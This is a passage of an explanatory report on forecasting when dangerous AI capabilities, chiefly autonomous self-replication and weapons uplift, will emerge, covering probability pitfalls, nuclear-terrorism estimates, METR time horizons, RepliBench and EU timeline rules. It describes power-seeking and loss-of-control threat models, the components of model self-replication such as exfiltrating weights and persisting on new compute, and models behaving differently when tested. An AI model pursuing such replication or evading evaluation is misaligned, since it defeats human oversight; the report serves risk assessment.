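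The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed a general explanation, support theory. It holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that the same event seems more likely when its description lists more of the ways it could happen. Each description has a "support", the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and its judged probability is its share of the total support. If "an AI-assisted attack" has a support of 2 and "no attack" has 8, the judged probability of an attack is 20%. If the assessor instead splits the same event into attacks by novices and attacks by trained people, each with a support of 1.5, the judged probability rises to 27%.

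An assessor who lists five kinds of misuse but has only one line for a model's own conduct will therefore probably rate misuse too high relative to the model's conduct. The assessor can check for this by asking one group for the probability of the whole and another for the probabilities of the parts, then comparing the answers. The line for "any other cause" needs its own argument, because the experiment suggests people will give it too little probability.

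### Long chains and the multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting an event into alternatives tends to raise its estimated probability, while splitting it into steps that must all succeed tends to lower it. The standard example of the second effect is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump had to pass six stages, with at best an even chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Even chances at the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put him at 75%.

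Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and reasoning, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the errors behind it. People forget that the probability of each stage should assume success at all the earlier ones. Even when they remember, they adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success is less persuasive than seeing one. They overlook ways to skip a stage, as Trump did when he won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so each extra stage lowers the product, and a motivated sceptic can always lower it further by listing more stages. *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that Silver's 2% may have been reasonable beforehand, since many people were surprised. The mistake was more probably in the later stages, where he should have given much more than 50% to a candidate who had already won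 so often.

The first error can be large. Suppose half of all would-be attackers are competent and pass each of six steps 90% of the time, and the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 50% at every step, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%. But competent attackers pass all six steps 53% of the time, so an attacker chosen at random has about a 27% chance. The product of the averages is too low because an attacker who has passed five steps is almost certainly competent and has about a 90% chance of passing the sixth.

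Yudkowsky calls the whole method "a doomed methodology" and recommends never using it. This goes too far, because by a theorem of probability, the chance that every step happens is the product of the steps' probabilities, provided each one assumes the earlier steps. The two-factor split is also a chain, with two links, so an assessor who took the advice literally would have to give it up too. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) describes the opposite error, in which people allegedly fail to multiply when events in a chain are independent. An assessor who refused to multiply would probably overestimate the likelihood of long, difficult plots.

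Multiplying fewer factors is safer because errors compound. If an assessor sets every factor 20% too low, the product is 36% too low with two factors, 74% too low with six, and about 99% too low with twenty.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is the best-known long chain in the debate about AI. Roughly, its six premises are that (1) it becomes possible to build capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build them without a harmful tendency to seek power than to build superficially useful ones with it; (4) some systems with this tendency are deployed and do great damage; (5) their power-seeking grows until humanity has lost control; and (6) the loss of control is an existential catastrophe. Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises, which formally meets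 Yudkowsky's first complaint but cannot ensure that a reader really imagines a world in which the first five are true.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns this chain into a program in which users enter their own probabilities. One set of entries gives a 0.37% chance of catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked several researchers to review Carlsmith's argument and give their own figures, and their median result is 9.15%, about 25 times as high. Modest differences at each premise can produce a gap this large. If all six probabilities were equal, 39% for each would give 0.37%, and 67% for each would give 9.15%.

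The length of the chain draws opposite criticisms. Some sceptics of AI risk find no specific fault in such arguments but distrust them because they depend on many things being true. Yudkowsky's complaint implies that the same chain makes the risk look too small. Both could be right about different readers, since a long chain helps anyone who wants a low number and also gives critics many premises to dispute. Some of the reviewers did not accept that Carlsmith's premises were the right way to divide the question, and the program records no result for them. The program also lets users weigh the chain against broader comparisons, such as past technological changes, which is a sensible precaution, though the weights are as subjective as the probabilities.

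### Bunn and Mueller on nuclear terrorism

Analysts of nuclear terrorism had this argument well before the debate about AI. No terrorist group had ever set off a nuclear bomb, so analysts had no past frequency to work from. Two scholars each broke the event into steps and reached very different estimates.

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumes two groups capable enough to have some chance of success, each with a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a bomb or the material for one. They have four ways to do so:

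| Way of getting the material | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20% chance of getting the material. Multiplying by a 40% chance of making a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it gives 5.6% per attempt. With 0.6 attempts a year, this comes to 3.4% a year and 29% over a decade. Bunn presents these numbers as one plausible set. If he halves the chances of getting the material and of making a working bomb, the ten-year figure falls to 8%.

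John Mueller, a political scientist who thinks the danger of nuclear terrorism is exaggerated, counted 20 steps in the plot he judged most likely and put its chance of success at "worse than one in a million". If each step has a one in two chance of success, the chance that all 20 succeed is about one in a million. If each has a one in three chance, it is about one in 3.5 billion, close to the lowest figure that Downes and Hobbs (2017) attribute to him in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*.

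Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, objects that a group would have to complete some of the steps on Mueller's list before it could try to get the material, so their probability during an attempt is 100%. He adds that other steps are unnecessary, such as having a skilled team already waiting in the target country. Allison is right to point out these two standard errors with long chains, but they explain only part of the difference between Mueller's estimate and Bunn's. If eight of the 20 steps drop out and the other twelve each have a 50% chance, the overall probability is still only about one in 4,100, far below Bunn's 5.6%.

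Bunn's four alternatives and repeated attempts explain little of the rest of the gap, since 0.6 attempts a year means only six in a decade. Most of the gap comes from how likely each man thinks success is at a typical step. Twenty steps at about 87% each would give Bunn's 5.6% per attempt. The two men therefore disagree about whether a group serious enough to try would usually overcome each obstacle or fail at about half of them. Researchers could investigate this by studying how often capable terrorist groups have completed comparably difficult steps in other plots.

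No terrorist group has detonated a nuclear bomb in the twenty years since Bunn published his estimate, but this does not settle his disagreement with Mueller. The chance of twenty years without a detonation is about 50% with Bunn's inputs and nearly 100% with Mueller's, so the evidence favours Mueller by only two to one. Governments also spent billions of dollars on nuclear security over that period, which should have lowered Bunn's figures.

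Downes and Hobbs conclude that there is too little data on nuclear terrorism to estimate a meaningful probability. They find that expert estimates differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, though this range is about one order of magnitude too wide because they treat Allison's estimate of more than 50% over a decade as a yearly figure. They recommend using probability models to find where analysts disagree and what to study next. Bunn's and Mueller's chains are useful for both, but an official choosing between security programmes still needs some idea of how large the risk is.

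Their more useful criticism is that chains like Bunn's treat terrorists as if they were machine parts with fixed failure rates. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to other attacks, such as hostage-taking and assassinations, that killed a similar number of people. Using Bunn's numbers, if governments made insider theft impossible and the groups that would have chosen it gave up, the chance of getting the material would fall from 20% to 11%. If those groups instead switched to the other three methods in the same proportions as before, it would fall only to about 16%. Similarly, if one AI company makes its model impossible to misuse, the risk falls by less than that model's share of the misuse, as long as people can switch to an open-weight model with the same ability.

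## Estimating whether and when the capability appears

The calculations so far have taken the chance of emergence and the spread of possible dates as given. The method for estimating them depends mostly on how much data there is. With several years of measurements on one scale, an assessor can extend the trend. Without any measurements, the assessor has only formulas for events that have never happened and the opinions of people who follow the field. Autonomous replication is fairly well measured, but novice weapons uplift is not.

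### Extending a measured trend

The best-known trend in AI capabilities comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They run a model on these tasks and fit a curve of its success rate against the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. These horizons lie roughly on a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, so the horizon doubles at roughly regular intervals.

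If the latest horizon is H₀, the threshold is H and the horizon doubles every D months, the wait is:

time to threshold = D × log₂(H / H₀)

The latest usable starting point is the time horizon of "at least 16 hours" that METR reported in May 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model evaluated that March. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019, so three to seven months is a fair range. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

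If a model needs a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, to replicate unaided, horizons would have to double 3.3 times from 16 hours, which would take 10 to 23 months. Counting from March 2026, such a model would arrive between January 2027 and February 2028. But nobody knows the right threshold. A model that spreads only to unprotected devices might need 40 hours, and one that has to keep ahead of defenders might need 1,000.

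| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 3 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 1.3 | 4 months | 9 months |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 3.3 | 10 months | 23 months |
| 1,000 hours (half a working year) | 6.0 | 18 months | 42 months |

The possible wait now runs from 4 to 42 months, and the choice of threshold accounts for most of that range. Raising the threshold from 40 to 1,000 hours multiplies the wait by 4.5, while moving from the fastest doubling time to the slowest multiplies it by 2.3. An assessor with limited time should therefore find out how long the dangerous task takes a skilled person before refining the estimate of the doubling time.

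An assessor can also use the table to estimate probabilities. If every doubling time from three to seven months is equally likely, and so is every number of doublings from 1.3 to 6.0, the chance that some model has crossed the threshold is 5% by October 2026, 26% by March 2027 and 76% by March 2028. Equal weights are arbitrary, and an assessor with reasons to favour one end of a range should weight that end more heavily. The result is a probability distribution over dates, which the timed formula for harm requires.

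METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and that its June 2026 figures, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, are not robust. The starting point is therefore a lower bound. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, every wait in the table is one doubling too long. All three thresholds also lie above the range METR can currently measure, so a model could cross any of them without the chart showing it.

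A 50% success rate may also be the wrong standard. A replicating model can try again on another machine, so failing half the time might hardly slow it down. A novice following instructions for a dangerous synthesis can tolerate fewer failures. If the task requires 80% reliability and a model's 80% horizon is a fifth as long as its 50% horizon (an invented ratio), the wait grows by 2.3 doublings of the horizon, or 7 to 16 months.

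The largest assumption is that success on METR's tasks carries over to the hazard. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI developers, avoids this by measuring the horizon on particular kinds of work. A model reaches its hacking tier when it can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. One of its conditions for automated AI research similarly uses realistic machine-learning projects of at least eight hours. On METR's general tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The tasks differ, so this does not prove that it had reached either tier, but a company still working from the 2025 template had good reason to run the specific tests immediately. The general trend is much weaker evidence for weapons uplift, because software tasks don't involve laboratory work. A trend can also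 bend or jump, for reasons the next section covers.

### Tracking the components

When nobody has measured the whole ability over time, an assessor can break it into parts, measure each one, and estimate when the last will appear. RepliBench, the most developed example, groups its tasks into 20 families under four parts: obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, replicating onto new compute, and persisting there.

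Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five frontier models in 2025 on RepliBench, a benchmark of the abilities a model would need to replicate itself. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when they counted only the hardest version of each task. Models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy out model weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

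The 50% refers to at least one success in ten attempts, so if the attempts are independent, a model reaches it with a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt. Whether that is alarming depends on the consequences of failure. A model could fail repeatedly to rent a server with little consequence, but nine failed break-ins at the same company would probably alert somebody.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the AI Security Institute reported that models' success rate on its replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests used simplified tasks in controlled environments. The Institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions, partly because they remained weak at the later stages.

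Assessors usually extrapolate the odds of success, because a straight line through those two percentages would pass 100% within 18 months. A 5% success rate is odds of 1 to 19, and 60% is odds of 3 to 2, so the odds grew about 28-fold in two years, or 5.3-fold a year. At that rate, the success rate would reach 95% after another year and a half, between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027. However, two data points are weak evidence of a trend. The date is also only an estimate of when models would master the simplified tasks, which are much easier than what the earlier hazard statement requires.

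An overall success rate can also rise while one essential part makes no progress. A better approach is to estimate each part separately, then estimate the chance that models have mastered all of them. Suppose the chances that models master the four parts by the end of 2027 are 95%, 80%, 50% and 40%. If progress on each part is independent, the chance that they master all four is 15%. If the same general improvement drives all four, so that models never master the hardest part before the others, the chance is 40%. The true chance is probably nearer 40%, because a new model often improves on many tasks at once.

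Anthropic's October experiments showed that completing the whole sequence is harder than doing the steps separately. The assessor therefore has to multiply the estimate by the chance that, if models can do every step, some model can also combine them within the period. RepliBench provides no evidence about this chance, which is best estimated from end-to-end tests.

### Watching precursors

A component is part of the dangerous capability, while a precursor only has to be easier than that capability, measurable and likely to appear before it. Precursors provide most of the available evidence on weapons uplift, because nobody will test whether a model can help someone build a real weapon. Typical precursors are the ability to answer questions about laboratory protocols and about troubleshooting virology experiments.

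The most useful precursors are those that the dangerous ability requires, since a model that lacks one of them must also lack the dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly uses some evaluations that can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, though passing them doesn't establish that it has. OpenAI also treats the abilities testers elicit on one occasion as a lower bound on what the model can do, which weakens any conclusion from a failed test.

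Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model gives novices real uplift. A model with that ability passes the precursor test 90% of the time, failing otherwise because of poor elicitation, and a model without it passes half the time. If the model passes, the chance that it gives uplift rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40), or 31%. If it fails, the chance falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.40), or about 5%. If nearly every model without the ability also passed, a pass would barely have changed the estimate. This often happens with easy tests as models improve.

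Developers often use precursors more bluntly. METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think treated their models as possibly having reached their thresholds for biological weapons, as a precaution. In its template, METR then presumes that any model with similar scores on biological proxy tests is in the same tier, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study of novices, indicates otherwise. This is a sensible rule for switching on safeguards, but an assessor who used it to estimate likelihood would set the chance of emergence to 100% on evidence that, in the example above, supports 31%. METR acknowledges in the template that benchmark scores don't map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm.

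A precursor also has to give enough warning. METR's template suggests running quick tests at each doubling of effective computing power, among other occasions. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, effective computing power grows ninefold a year, which means it doubles every 3.8 months. If a precursor usually appears six months before the dangerous ability but emerges just after a test, the next test will leave little more than two months of warning. Work on any safeguard that takes longer than that to build has to begin from a forecast, before a test detects the precursor.

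### Events with no record

An assessor without a usable trend can look for a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and count how they turned out. One small class is the gaps between a developer's first model at one risk tier and its first at the next. OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, and named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, about seven months later. If nothing distinguishes the next such gap from this one, it is equally likely to be shorter or longer than seven months. With k past gaps, the chance that the next one is longer than all of them is 1/(k + 1).

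It is difficult to judge whether the next gap will be comparable. An agent gets feedback from software within seconds but waits days for a laboratory culture, so the gaps in biology could easily be longer. The timing of a company's announcement may also reflect when it tested and how cautious it was, as well as what its model could do.

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, needs no similar cases. It starts by treating every possible yearly probability p as equally plausible. After n years without the event, the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, because low probabilities explain a clean record better. The average of p under those weights gives the chance for the next year:

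P(event next year) = 1 / (n + 2)

If the capability has not appeared in n years, the chance that it stays absent for m more years is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After three years without it, the chance that it appears is therefore 20% within the next year and 1 − 4/7, or 43%, within the next three. Counting the same three years as 36 months raises the three-year figure to 49%, so the unit of time matters little here.

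The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. If the count begins in 1956, around the start of AI as a research field, there are 70 clean years and the chance of emergence within three more is 4%. An assessor who starts in 2023, on the grounds that no earlier model could have replicated itself, counts three clean years and gets 43%. Both apply the rule correctly. The later date is easier to defend for replication, since years in which an event was impossible are no evidence about its chance in years when it is possible.

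The rule also starts with a 50% chance in the first year, which is high for most difficult technologies. An assessor who would have given a first-year chance of f can instead use 1 / (1/f + n) after n years without the capability. If f is 10% and the capability hasn't appeared in three years, the chance that it appears in the fourth is 7.7%.

Another way to improve the estimate is to count doublings of effective computing power instead of years. Suppose there have been 30 doublings since the first model that could plausibly have counted as a trial, and no replicator has appeared. Ninefold yearly growth would bring 9.5 more doublings in three years, and the rule gives a 23% chance that the capability emerges during them. This estimate falls if progress slows, but it still assumes that each doubling is equally likely to produce the capability. Later doublings probably matter more because the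 models are closer to it.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on an event's probability, whereas Laplace's rule gives an average. If an event has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. The approximation is good above about 30 trials. With three trials it gives a useless 100%, while the exact solution is the 63% mentioned earlier for three years without the event.

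Repeated tests can put an upper limit on a model's success rate. If a model fails a start-to-finish replication test 60 times out of 60, its success rate on that test is below 5% with 95% confidence. That limit offers little reassurance, because somebody can run a model thousands of times, and even a success rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts. The limit also applies only to that model, with those tools and that elicitation method, so it is evidence about whether the capability exists now and very little evidence about whether it will exist next year.

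### Pooling forecasts

The remaining method requires only forecasters willing to give numbers. The assessor asks each forecaster for a spread of dates for the same statement, then combines the answers. The statement has to pass the clairvoyance test, or the combined figure will be an average of answers to different questions.

The method of combining forecasts can change the estimate substantially. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of emergence within three years at 1%, 30% and 80%. The mean is 37% and the median is 30%. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which here gives 21% because it treats the very low forecast as strong evidence. The mean is safer if the assessor suspects that one of the three is right but cannot tell which, because it gives the 80% forecast more influence. The median ignores how extreme the outer forecasts are, which limits the effect of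 an unreliable forecaster but also of one who knows something the others don't.

### The EU's timeline estimates

A provider that signs the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must estimate, for each systemic risk with defined tiers, when it expects one of its models to pass the highest tier that any of its models has reached so far (Measure 1.1, point (2)(c)). The chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

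The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It may draw on surveys and on aggregate forecasts that providers produce together, and the provider must state its assumptions and uncertainties. The Code also requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, considering how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, so a timeline could be badly out of date before the next annual review. Signatories must review sooner if they have reason to think their framework no longer fits the risks.

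METR's template has fields for the chance of exceeding the current tier within a stated number of months and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date. With an assumed distribution for the waiting time, the percentiles are enough to calculate the chance for any period. If a provider entered percentiles of 6, 18 and 54 months, and the logarithm of the waiting time followed a normal distribution, the chance of a higher tier within three years would be 79%.

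Few of these estimates are public. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's latest revision, Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate frameworks to meet regulatory requirements, while Google has kept its existing one. OpenAI's framework is also the public summary that the Code calls for. It describes three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but gives no dates. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted version, which may include estimates. Anthropic's rough projection that small models will be able to replicate by the end of 2026 is closer to a published timeline, but it came with a research report and concerns small models in general.

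The measure also has a gap, because a company whose model is already in its top tier has no higher tier to put a date on. OpenAI's highest hacking tier, Tier 3, closely matches the Critical level that OpenAI says Astra has reached. METR's template avoids this gap by always including at least one tier beyond the developer's current models.

In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, where the Commission meets the companies that have signed the Code, discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view and updating it regularly. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a summary by the digital-policy project CADE, adds that research organisations presented forecasting methods, which further work would refine. The next meeting, on 17 July, covered monitoring models after release and clauses that let a company change its safety approach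 when competitors deploy riskier models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

An industry-wide estimate would be valuable, but the companies' estimates do not yet refer to the same event. Each company forecasts when it will exceed its own highest tier, so a leading company and a follower may be forecasting different levels of ability. Their tiers also use different baselines. OpenAI's middle tier for chemical and biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's higher threshold compares it with the best models of 2023. The Taskforce would need one shared threshold for each risk before it could combine the estimates.

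Even then, a government would need the chance that at least one company crosses the shared threshold, because a capability emerges when the first model anywhere has it. Averaging the companies' estimates doesn't give that figure. Suppose three companies each see a 30% chance of crossing within a year. The average is 30%, but if the three are independent, the chance that at least one crosses is about 66%. If they all depend on the same advances and tend to cross together, it stays close to 30%. Companies that copy each other's methods and buy the same chips are not independent, so the figure should be somewhere between, and the AI Office would have to ask how often the companies have reached earlier levels at about the same time.

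The AI Office may lack the people to do so. In a 2025 statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that nobody at the Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development and thinking through what it meant for the Office's work. They asked for a technical foresight unit.

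## Why emergence resists extrapolation

Extrapolating a trend to forecast a dangerous capability assumes that the measured quantity will keep changing as it has and that the capability will keep pace with it. Both assumptions can fail, for largely unrelated reasons. Some make the capability arrive earlier than forecast and others later, so an assessor can't correct for them by shifting every date in the same direction.

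### Smooth skill, abrupt success

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and failing any one of them ruins it. If a model completes each step with probability r, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability r²⁰. A model that is 90% reliable per step completes the task 12% of the time, while one that is 95% reliable completes it 36% of the time and one that is 99% reliable completes it 82% of the time. A gain of nine percentage points per step can therefore take a model from usually failing the task to usually completing it.

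In the table below, the failure rate per step halves every year, which is about as smooth as progress gets.

| Year | Failure rate per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.2% | Near zero |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 88% | 53% |

A tester who gave each year's model 20 attempts at the 100-step task would probably see no success for three years. Three years later, the model would succeed about half the time.

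An assessor who can measure single steps should extrapolate the failure rate per step and calculate the success rate on the whole task from that. If every step must succeed and steps fail independently at the same rate, the task length a model completes half the time, measured in steps, is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate, so it doubles whenever the failure rate halves. This could explain why METR's time horizons grow steadily while success on any one long task seems to appear suddenly.

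Real tasks only loosely fit the assumption that every minute of work carries the same risk of failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes 2025 models that completed 2.5-hour software tasks half the time. Under the constant-risk assumption, those models would succeed on 80% of 48-minute tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. They reached 80% only on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, and fell below 25% at four hours. The assumption explains the shape of the curve better than it predicts particular values.

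Multiplying the success rates of each step also assumes that a failed step is final. If a model with a 90% chance of success at each step notices every failure and retries once with the same chance, its reliability per step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in long workflows, so improvements there could have a large effect. They would help a model replicate itself more than they would help with weapons work, because software gives faster feedback than a laboratory.

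### The dispute over abrupt emergence

Abrupt emergence is the sudden appearance of a capability as models grow. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models' scores on some standard tests changed suddenly and unpredictably with scale. In the 2023 paper "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo traced many of the jumps to the way researchers had scored the tests. Some tests also had too few questions to detect a low success rate.

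The way a test is scored can make steady improvement look abrupt, for the same reason that success on a multi-step task can rise abruptly as each step becomes more reliable. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90% as it grows. Its score rises steadily if each correct digit earns credit. If only a fully correct answer counts, and errors on different digits are independent, its score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%.

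The replies limited the criticism but did not restore the original claim. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that performance on particular tasks becomes predictable only after a model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, falls below a certain level. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the later work and concludes that a careful choice of metric removes only some of the irregularity. Some scores fall as models grow, and others fall and then recover.

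The critics are right that scoring with partial credit reveals progress earlier, and an assessor should ask for it wherever a test allows it. But a novice who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to make a weapon has no weapon, so harm can begin abruptly even if a better metric would have shown the underlying skill improving for years.

Bengio and colleagues write that "researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will have certain capabilities". They accept that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and computing power, have held over six orders of magnitude in model size. But they describe these laws as observed regularities that could break down beyond current experience, and point out that the laws predict technical measures, not usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its improvements were in line with the laws. They warn that a government can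 underestimate a fast-emerging capability or overreact to a technical advance that never becomes practical.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable skills

Developers can forecast a large model's training loss well before they train it, but they have difficulty predicting a particular skill from that loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated where the predictability disappears.

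One study tested five families of open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice tests and measured how closely a model's score on each question followed the computing power used to train it. The first score was the probability that the model gave to the correct answer among all possible continuations of the text. On a set of school science questions called ARC Challenge, this score had a strong correlation with computing power, above 0.75, for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers counted only the probabilities of the answers on offer, as a multiple-choice test does. Converting these probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened the relationship further.

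Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four answers a probability of 40%. If it spreads the other 60% evenly, each wrong answer gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 60% on one wrong answer, it answers incorrectly. To predict the score, a forecaster needs to know how the probabilities of particular mistakes change with scale, and these vary by orders of magnitude between models that give the correct answer the same probability. The variation does not average out over many questions. Even a smoother metric, the Brier score, which measures the distance between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, recovered little of the lost predictability. This finding comes from a researcher who had earlier led a paper attributing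 many of the jumps to the choice of metric.

Later studies differ on how predictable task performance is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to extrapolate task scores from detailed loss data. Its mean absolute error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, which was 44% lower than that of a widely used type of scaling law.

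Emergence is hard to predict partly because simple curves are weak predictors, and better tools can make it more predictable. These tools would help forecast weapons uplift only if someone had already measured the relevant skill in many smaller models. An average error of about two percentage points also matters more when a model's success rate is close to zero, where the difference between 0.1% and 2% could determine whether a hazard exists.

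*Small-Scale Experiments* describes a finding that loss corresponds closely to capability, even across changes of architecture, as long as the training data stay the same. But commercial developers change their data from one model to the next. Adding a large collection of laboratory protocols, for example, might barely change a model's overall loss while greatly improving the one skill an assessor is worried about.

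### Gains without a larger model

A trend plotted against model size leaves out everything else that makes a model better. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as training the model further on specific kinds of task and letting it use more computing power to work out an answer.

Techniques such as giving a model more computing power when it answers can produce gains that look like a jump. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to be difficult for AI. When it appeared in 2024, the best systems solved under 2% of them. In 2025, with the extra computing power, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 25% and its smaller, cheaper o4-mini about 20%. Someone who had plotted scores against model size would have had no reason to expect 20% from a small model.

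Uncertainty about training methods also grows quickly with time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developers need about a third as much computing power each year to reach the same performance, but the evidence can't rule out a yearly improvement of anywhere from two to six times. After three years, the same hardware could achieve what would take between 8 and 216 times as much computing power today. A forecast that converts three years into a number of doublings of effective computing power carries that uncertainty.

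Tools and elicitation can raise a model's ability without retraining. In the retry calculation, for example, a few lines of software that check each step and repeat the failures could take a model across a capability threshold. This weakens any forecast based on counting new models. A model that tested below the threshold in January may be above it in June because somebody has built a better way of using it, and if its weights are public, the developer can't withdraw it. The assessor should therefore consider both what people will be able to do with existing models during the forecast period and which new models will be released.

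Trends can also slow down. Bengio and colleagues include four OECD scenarios in which AI progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, all of which the OECD considers plausible. It compares a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. A forecaster extrapolating in 1955 from thirty years of excellent data would have badly overestimated speeds in 1985. The OECD compares acceleration to DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

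### What benchmarks miss

Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score would not by itself predict the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, applies the idea to AI and lists familiar ways in which scores mislead. Models may have seen the questions during training, the answer key may be wrong, and rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift the results sharply.

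Kearns also found that when researchers use the standard statistical method to extract underlying abilities from many benchmark scores, the main "ability" appears to be largely a proxy for model size. This makes precursors harder to interpret. If scores on virology, chemistry and laboratory troubleshooting tests all rise together, an assessor might count them as three pieces of evidence that weapons uplift is near, when they rose together mostly because the models got bigger.

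Performance on a test can differ greatly from performance in real use, even on the same task. Bengio and colleagues mention a study in which tools for detecting fake images and videos performed about 50% worse on real-world fakes than on the usual benchmarks. They also warn that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. Such differences usually mean that a dangerous ability arrives later than benchmark scores suggest. It could also arrive earlier, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them, which makes negative results harder to interpret.

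According to Kearns, models already beat the average person on so many benchmarks that some researchers worry about a shortage of difficult tasks. A benchmark saturates when the best models score close to the maximum. Small differences in accuracy near the maximum have the largest effect on long tasks, but a saturated benchmark can't measure them reliably. On a test of single questions, the difference between 95% and 99% looks trivial and may be smaller than the errors in the answer key. On a task that requires 20 correct steps in a row, those accuracies give success rates of 36% and 82%. An assessor whose precursor test has saturated should treat the trend as ending there, rather than reading the flat line as a sign that progress has stopped.

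### Behaviour too rare for the tests

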